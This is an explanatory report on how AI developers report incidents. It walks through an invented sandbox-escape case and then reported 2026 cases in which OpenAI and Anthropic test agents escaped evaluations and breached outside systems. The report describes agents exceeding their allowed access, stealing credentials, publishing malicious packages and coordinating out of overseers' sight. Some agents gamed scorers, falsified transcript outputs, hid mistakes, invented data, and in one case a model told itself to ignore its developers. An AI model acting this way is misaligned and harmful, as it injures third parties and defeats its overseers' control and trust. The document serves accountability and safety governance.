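# Incident reporting by AI developers: the rules, and what companies know when they report

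## What an incident report is and when the clock starts

An AI incident report is a notice from the developer or operator of an AI system to someone outside the company, usually a public authority, that the system has caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar reporting systems, but the practice is new for AI. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring reports, and US federal agencies have published voluntary practices. Officials faced their first hard cases in 2026, including the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. Even so, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report.

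Much of the dispute over these rules is about timing. A company rarely knows on the first day what its system did, to whom, or how many times, so the deadline also determines how much it can report.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or enables harm, or acts outside the limits its developer set. Official definitions tend to be narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, counts an event only if it harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that takes submissions from anyone, also accepts alleged "near harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared these and other definitions and found that most of the policy-oriented ones require harm to have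 already happened.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses a different test, based on control ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI). The guidance concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or command line. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that escapes its test environment and then does nothing further may well have caused a control incident, though this would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

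A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) places it on a scale of four steps: a hazard is a flaw in a system, a situation arises once that flaw meets the outside world, a near miss is an event that could then have done harm, and a harm event is one that did. The line between a near miss and an incident depends on whether the test is harm or control. If an agent tries to log in to a stranger's server and the password fails, the attempt is a near miss under the harm test, but it can already be an incident under the control test because the agent has left its assigned task. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

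Most of the new duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use proxies for it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that US state bills often combine a high threshold of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) with a threshold of compute cost or revenue. The EU's compute threshold is lower, and EU officials can also designate smaller models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that compute is a poor guide to the risk an agent poses, and would look at its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. Their objection is serious for small, freely downloadable models, but it matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which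 are frontier developers on any of these tests.

### Six moments in an invented case

The following case is invented, and so are the companies in it.

On 2 March a frontier developer, Norland, runs an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations before release and with some safeguards switched off. The model acts as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. Its task is to break into a dummy web shop, but someone has misconfigured the sandbox and left a route to the internet open. The event occurs when the agent finds the route, guesses the password of a parcel company's real server and copies a customer file. Norland's computers store a transcript of what the model read, reasoned, wrote and did during the run, but nobody reads it.

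Detection comes on 20 March, when an engineer notices traffic to an unfamiliar address in the network logs. At that point she knows only that one run reached one outside machine. On 24 March a colleague reads the transcript, sees the copied file and traces the address to the parcel company. Norland's lawyers then take until 27 March to find the event reportable, meaning that it meets the legal definition. On 28 March Norland telephones the parcel company. This is notice to the affected party, meaning a person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the incident touched. Norland notifies the authority on 30 March, in a first report that describes one run and one server.

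A search of older transcripts turns up two more runs in which the agent got out the same way, the earliest on 11 February. On 9 April Norland sends the authority a supplementary report, which is any later filing that adds to, corrects or closes the first. Norland makes the incident public in a post on its website on 21 April.

Between the two filings, Norland learned which models, runs, systems, people and data the incident involved, and over what period. The reported date of the event also changed by nineteen days. Reporting forms do not always handle such changes well. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has separate fields for the start date, the end date and the date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission has not formally defined any of them, so the "end" could be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. One remedy they mention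 is to have the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

The six moments can come in a different order. The parcel company might have spotted the intruder first and telephoned Norland. A 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Companies also don't give notice soon after detection unless something forces them to. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has apologised for its handling of a breach of an Australian government website and has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

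### What a reporting rule has to settle

Every reporting rule needs a trigger, the legal condition that makes an event reportable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the trigger should be narrow, because broad definitions bring in so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and vague definitions lead each company to report something different. It says near misses should go through voluntary channels. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to file the reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, instead recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Norland's case happened during an evaluation,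 so a rule that covered only products on the market would not have required a report.

The clock is the time allowed for a report, and when it starts can matter more than how long it runs. The table applies two common time limits to Norland, with three possible starting points.

| The clock starts at | Date in the invented case | 72 hours end on | 15 days end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 2 March | 5 March | 17 March |
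| Discovery | 20 March | 23 March | 4 April |
| Reasonable belief | 24 March | 27 March | 8 April |

If the clock starts when the incident occurs, the deadline passes before anyone at Norland has noticed anything. This rule would penalize slow detection, which may be what a legislator wants, but it cannot make a company report an incident sooner if the company does not know about it. A 72-hour clock from discovery ends on 23 March, when Norland has only an odd line in a network log and does not know whose machine it was. Reasonable belief means the developer has reasonable grounds to think the event meets the trigger, which Norland has by 24 March. Its report of 30 March is in time under two of the six combinations and late under the other four.

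"Discovery" is also ambiguous. If a rule doesn't define the word, Norland's lawyers could argue that the company discovered only some traffic on 20 March and didn't discover an incident until 24 March. A rule that started the clock when the lawyers reached their own conclusion, on 27 March, would be even weaker, because a company could delay the deadline by not reaching a conclusion.

The rule must also name a recipient. NIST, NSA and CISA treat affected parties, government and the public as three separate recipients, each with its own practice. These recipients have different needs. The parcel company has to change a password today, while an authority may want to know whether other developers have the same fault. A legal duty to report also achieves little unless the recipient can act on the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governments on their arrangements,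 has separate entries for an official channel, a legal duty, onward sharing between institutions, and published records showing that officials have handled a specific case.

Short deadlines do the most damage when drafters are careless about what a report must contain. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline which assumes the company has finished its root-cause analysis will lead to either unreliable reports or an impossible workload. (The root cause is the underlying failure without which the incident would not have happened. For Norland, it might be the misconfigured route or the fact that nobody was reading transcripts.) This is a sound objection to demanding too much in the first report, but not to short deadlines themselves. The European Commission's template initially covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The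 OECD's framework includes detailed categories of cause from the outset. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that even the number of people harmed may be better left to a follow-up.

That approach depends on a duty to update. Without one, the authority's file on Norland would still describe one run and one server and give the wrong starting month.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) notes that this would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Companies also fear exposing trade secrets, which can lead to under-reporting, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). Its counterexample is European aviation, where reporting is partly mandatory and partly voluntary, authorities must remove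 identifying details from reports, and people are not punished for reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that some US systems allow anonymous or confidential reports, and that some in aviation also offer limited immunity from enforcement. GovAI proposes trying a safe harbour for AI developers, meaning legal protection for companies that report promptly and candidly.

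However, removing detail makes a report less informative. The scheme in *Beyond Predictable Paths* replaces narrative with categories broad enough that no single report stands out. A reader would learn that a sandbox failed at some developer, but probably not how it failed.

### Why the purposes pull apart

Each of these choices should depend on what the report is for. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, urges policymakers to tie cyber reporting rules to their public purposes, and they need to do the same for AI rules.

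Emergency responders need a report within hours. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, lists coordinating the response to major incidents, where speed is critical, among its main reasons for wanting AI incident reports. The authority has to know which systems are in danger, whether the agent is still running and whom to call. The developer can explain the cause later. Warning others takes somewhat longer, because another developer with the same gap in its sandbox needs enough technical detail to find it. That detail would also help an attacker, so the warning should go to many developers but few other people until the developers have fixed the gap.

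Learning takes longer still, because it requires root causes, comparison across companies and many near misses. For this purpose, a report with the right explanation after two months is more useful than one with the wrong explanation after two days. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international reporting pilot in October 2026 so that lessons from serious incidents would not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Enforcement requires a complete, dated account of who knew what and when, with a name attached, and a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers write it.

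Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, found that few serve both learning and accountability. A voluntary channel that goes straight to the regulator fails if the prospect of a fine keeps people from using it. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for separate goals. Staged reports can ease part of the conflict, since a brief notice on the first day helps with the emergency response and a full report two months later helps people learn from the incident. But staging does not make reports more candid, because the engineer who writes the later one still has to consider who will read it.

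Another way to reconcile the purposes is to set shorter deadlines for more severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest, and CSIS found that California's law and the EU's code of practice already have tiers by severity. But someone has to grade the incident before its scope is clear. On 20 March, for example, Norland could not have said whether it was dealing with a stray connection or a stolen customer file.

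### Reports, company posts and database entries

A report to an authority is a formal notice that the public may never see. If the report is mandatory, a rule sets what triggers it, when it is due and what it must contain, and the company can face consequences for leaving something out.

A company's own blog post can contain far more than an official form requires, including long technical accounts. But the company chooses whether to post, when, and which facts to include. Developers also exchange information privately, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary agreement to do so since March 2025. The Forum warns that companies would share less if taking part in such exchanges triggered a duty to report. For now, much of the information about incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research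 and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the firms' agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

Public incident databases are further removed from the events they record. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions screened by its editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies on press coverage. Both can record harms that no developer has admitted, but Wei and Heim found that these databases lack industry and government backing and often lack the information needed for safety learning. An entry on Norland would probably rest on the company's post of 21 April and press coverage of it. The entry would not say when the engineer saw the traffic or when the lawyers reached their conclusion, unless Norland had chosen to publish those dates. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether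 the report of 30 March was late.

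## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and entered outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, five weeks after the company first admitted its part. Although OpenAI was reporting on itself, the report gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can work out fairly closely what people at the company knew on a given day.

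The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the trouble started in the one service they shared, an in-house copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplies software packages.

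### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, during a training run, agents first used the Artifactory server to leave messages. One needed a missing file and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and on 26 May some agents reached the internet through the same server. OpenAI writes that around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

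Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, OpenAI's agents found six strangers' Hugging Face login tokens exposed on the public web and used them to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach, and says it came from an unrelated research workload. It is not clear whether the team that noticed the internet access also noticed this.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected systematic probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In its later investigation, OpenAI found that agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory the day before the warning.

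This is the hardest of the early decisions to defend. In May, the team may have seen little more than one agent behaving oddly, but the responders in June knew which evaluation was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. The agents' behavior in June would probably count as a control incident under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. But as far as the responders knew, nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed, and cheating by models is common. OpenAI describes "reward hacking", in which a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models. Staff who often see reward hacking may have thought this was another ordinary case of it.

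Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found a user account, repositories and plug-ins that nobody had authorised, all signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

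The repair was quick and closed the hole OpenAI knew about, but the agents came back through other flaws. The rebuild also wiped the old message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed, or what communication between agents might mean. Two other groups of employees had already seen the board.

The date on which OpenAI knew of the incident depends on whose knowledge counts. A law that starts its clock when the developer discovers an incident has to specify this. The clock would start around 26 May if an employee's observation is enough, and on 27 June if a responder's finding is required. If only the knowledge of incident response leaders counts, it could not start before 5 July.

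### Two investigations, one incident

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not know this was happening. Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut off its access on 13 July.

Three days later Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which works well as a first report because it separates what the company knew from what it did not. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had a log of more than 17,000 events. It was still assessing whether customer or partner data was affected, and it did not know which AI model the agent system had used. It suggested a hosted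 model with its safeguards defeated or an openly downloadable model with no restrictions, but did not mention the possibility of an AI company's own test. Hugging Face told law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI was one of those users. On 17 July, according to the technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

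At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity from accounts connected with Artifactory. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. They read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI says that on 19 July it had no indication of a connection with Hugging Face.

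Responders discovered the connection on 20 July, almost by accident. The agents had been keeping files in an outside storage account belonging to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own breach. It added that its investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

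Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The credentials showed that both companies were investigating the theft of the same keys, which, as OpenAI puts it, made a single incident possible. This was not proof, since stolen keys can pass between attackers. The storage account was stronger evidence, because both companies had found an intruder using the same private hiding place. The server name pointed to OpenAI itself, because it belonged to a machine inside OpenAI's research environment. It is hard to explain why that name would appear in Hugging Face's evidence unless the attack had passed through that environment.

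Neither company had enough information to link OpenAI's agents to the breach on its own. Hugging Face had the server name but on 16 July still could not say whose model was involved, while OpenAI had the agents and their files but did not know that the files came from the breach it had read about. OpenAI learned what had happened because it notified Hugging Face, whereas developers are usually expected to establish what happened before they notify the affected party. A developer that finished its own investigation before contacting outsiders would have missed that information.

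OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely link on 20 July and published on 21 July. Publication came quickly, two days after the alert and one day after the link was identified, but eight weeks after the internal team had seen the message board. The technical report gives dates for OpenAI's notices to JFrog and Hugging Face, but not for any notice to a public authority, in Europe or elsewhere.

### How the account changed

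On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings. The post gave no dates for the agents' actions and did not mention the events of May and June or the compromise of 5 July. OpenAI also wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is true of the alert on 19 July, which came six days after the intrusion ended, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI caught the intrusion in progress.

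Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted more detail on how the breach had happened. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists the day before that the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

Hugging Face published first, releasing a reconstruction on 27 July that covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July. Hugging Face could give this much detail partly because it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside system from which they had launched the attack. The reconstruction also answered the question about customer data that Hugging Face had left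 open on 16 July. The agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, and had read no customer records except operational metadata about search queries.

On 28 July, OpenAI added corrections to its own post. On 5 August, it presented a timeline of events going back to May in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. It published the technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

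| | OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI on 28 July | OpenAI on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | The "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype, never intended for release | The internal prototype drove most of the breach; GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part |
| Outside systems entered | Hugging Face | Also four accounts on four other services, and a few accounts during other evaluations | Details of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and of the account at Organization 1 |
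| Earliest activity by agents | No date | No date | First file written to Artifactory on 20 April, first message on 12 May |
| Earlier warnings to staff | None mentioned | None mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |

The change in the first row matters to anyone who uses OpenAI's products. The public can buy GPT-5.6 Sol, which the July post listed first, and "pre-release" suggested that the other model would soon be on sale too. A week later OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In their independent investigation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later estimated that about 95 per cent of the agents involved were running the internal prototype and about 5 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report adds a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra. Agents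 running it regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but OpenAI does not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face.

The list of outside parties is still incomplete. In July OpenAI said that the models had used one of the four accounts to relay and stage their activity and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. The August report covers uses like the first two at length but does not separately describe the read-only access. It names Modal but not Organization 1. Modal says that one customer's application running on its platform was compromised, but not the platform itself. METR and Redwood also withheld some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select evidence, because the terms mentioned third-party services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

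Even the explanation of why the agents did it has changed. In July, OpenAI believed the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The outside investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August post accepts that in many cases the agents already had the right answer and kept going because they wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. If a form had required a root cause on 21 July, OpenAI would have given one in good faith that was at least partly wrong.

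The difficulty of the investigation is a less likely explanation for why the information in the last row of the table came out so late. Reconstructing what a thousand agents did takes weeks, but an alert that staff handled on 27 June would normally leave a ticket or a message, which should be much easier to find. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk describes the agents' actions in detail but has no entry for the observation in late May or the alert of 27 June. The public learned what staff had seen well after it learned what the agents had done, though OpenAI may have needed time to connect the observation and the alert with the breach.

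### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

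OpenAI set an 18-day period for the investigators to examine, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The observation in late May, the alert of 19 July and the discovery of the link on 20 July all fall outside the period OpenAI set. The alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July fall within it, but the agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI's staff handled either.

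OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so in the text. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. OpenAI gave unusually generous access to the raw material, and the report is good evidence about the agents, but it is not an independent check on the company's conduct.

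The visits also show how slowly the scope of an incident like this becomes clear, even with the developer's full cooperation. Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, which OpenAI picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, four weeks after the alert, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators say they substantially revised their report after each return visit. They estimate that the final material covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack.

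The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out, and they caught errors that had gone unnoticed for some time.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, an agent had made the record show a false result for some command, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That may be compatible with the investigators' finding, since a log can accurately record a false output. Either way, an investigator cannot assume that a transcript shows what an agent did, and a first report that relies on one should leave room for correction.

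### What OpenAI concedes

Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US government is not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Any prosecution would depend heavily on what people at OpenAI knew before 11 July, which the company's critics have repeatedly questioned.

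OpenAI published two documents on the same day that differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". The post also lists, among the causes of the incident, weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated and responded to early warning signs. This is a substantial concession, and the post's wording better fits 27 June, when responders had the main facts and let the run continue.

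OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff thought it was safe to go on, or whether the team that saw the message board in May reported it to anyone. It also has not said who approved the restart on 7 July, two days after responders had found signs of an administrator-level compromise. It says a separate review of these processes is continuing.

OpenAI also argues that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. Before the incident, it already had AI systems that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves a little scepticism, because OpenAI improved the monitors using behaviour seen in this incident. More fundamentally, an alert did reach responders on 27 June, and they decided not to stop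 the run. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

### The thirty-minute rule

Under its new escalation rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers.

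The important change is that a run will now pause unless responders can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. They could hardly have shown that nothing was wrong, since they had just confirmed that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move around the network. On 19 July a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, both alerts came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning. The rule will close the gap only if OpenAI also applies it to alerts from conventional security tools.

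OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will set severity triggers, which list the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each one requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing a third party's security controls. The agents had done the first two by late May. The plan will also say which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, contact affected parties or approve a restart. Much of this was still planned in August, when OpenAI said it was developing the triggers and would name the teams.

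The published version of the plan sets a time limit for pausing but none for telling anyone outside the company. It provides for notifying affected parties only "where appropriate".

### The German wiki and the September disclosures

On 4 September, ten days after the technical report, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

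As far as published accounts show, the agents did not break into any company's production systems this time, and the site affected was a dormant wiki, which matters less than Hugging Face. But agents were again writing messages on a site that OpenAI did not own, and outsiders again told the public first. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. It also promised a framework within weeks.

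It published the framework on 16 September, along with six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working summaries telling itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models set out to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
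- A model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not obtain the real ones.
- In October and again in January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents on separate training tasks used Artifactory to exchange requests and answers, much as others had done in May.
- A group of agents shared a workbook through public hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

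None of these incidents was nearly as severe as the Hugging Face breach, and some were closer to near misses. The oldest dates from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it, though OpenAI may have discovered it long after it happened. Incidents like these rarely have an outside victim who might report them, so if the developer keeps quiet, others are unlikely to find out.

Under the new framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, who then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and up to twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. The third track, for larger investigations, takes longer and will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal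 to senior leadership if they are overruled. The company may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but it can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons.

The arrangement makes sense for research findings, where the simplest cases can come out first. It works less well for incidents that affect outsiders, because complex cases involving third parties go on the slowest track, as the Hugging Face breach would have. OpenAI in fact disclosed that breach one day after discovering the link, but Hugging Face had already made it public and was looking for the attacker. The framework's real test will be a serious case that no outsider has noticed, because its wording ("may") makes early notice optional.

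An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary". Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these, and California has taken the same view of the Hugging Face breach. Johnston wants legislators to expand the laws. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards, and that it hoped to help inform shared standards and regulations. For now, each developer decides how far back to look for incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations after the breach and said before the end of July that its models had hacked into three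 organisations during testing.

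## Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts, July to October 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing its enormous store of transcripts from tests of Claude, its family of AI models. No victim had complained, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the faulty tests knew that anything was wrong with them. Over the next eleven weeks, Anthropic ran two large searches and published four accounts of what its models had done. The later accounts corrected the first in several places, including on the cause.

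### Three incidents in a day

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On the first day, a Thursday, staff found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached it, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the evaluations, and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

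All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Claude could in fact reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

The three incidents spanned six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model that could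 no longer reach its assigned target searched for others and broke into an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic's figure of three organisations counts only those that Claude broke into. The owners of the other 14 systems had also run Claude's malicious code and would have a good claim to be counted as affected parties. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the package, but did not say in its July post that it had notified these owners or any public authority.

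The earliest of the six runs took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, helps to explain the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small sample is likely to miss events this rare. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance.

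### The incident the first search missed

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, the company had relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents searched the transcripts, because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access.

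Anthropic apparently made the mistake when choosing which transcripts to examine, not when reading them. The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online, and it did not know that this was possible in the missing set. But the January run took place in the same Irregular environment as the other three incidents, and the model got out by the same route as the internal research model had. A list of every run in that environment would presumably have included it.

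Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had also investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic learned something important about its own incident because it was preparing to deal with an outsider, as OpenAI had when it discovered the link to Hugging Face.

The January run involved an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end the run. The command for ending it did not work because Anthropic's own software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed some settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how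 much text it could process in one run.

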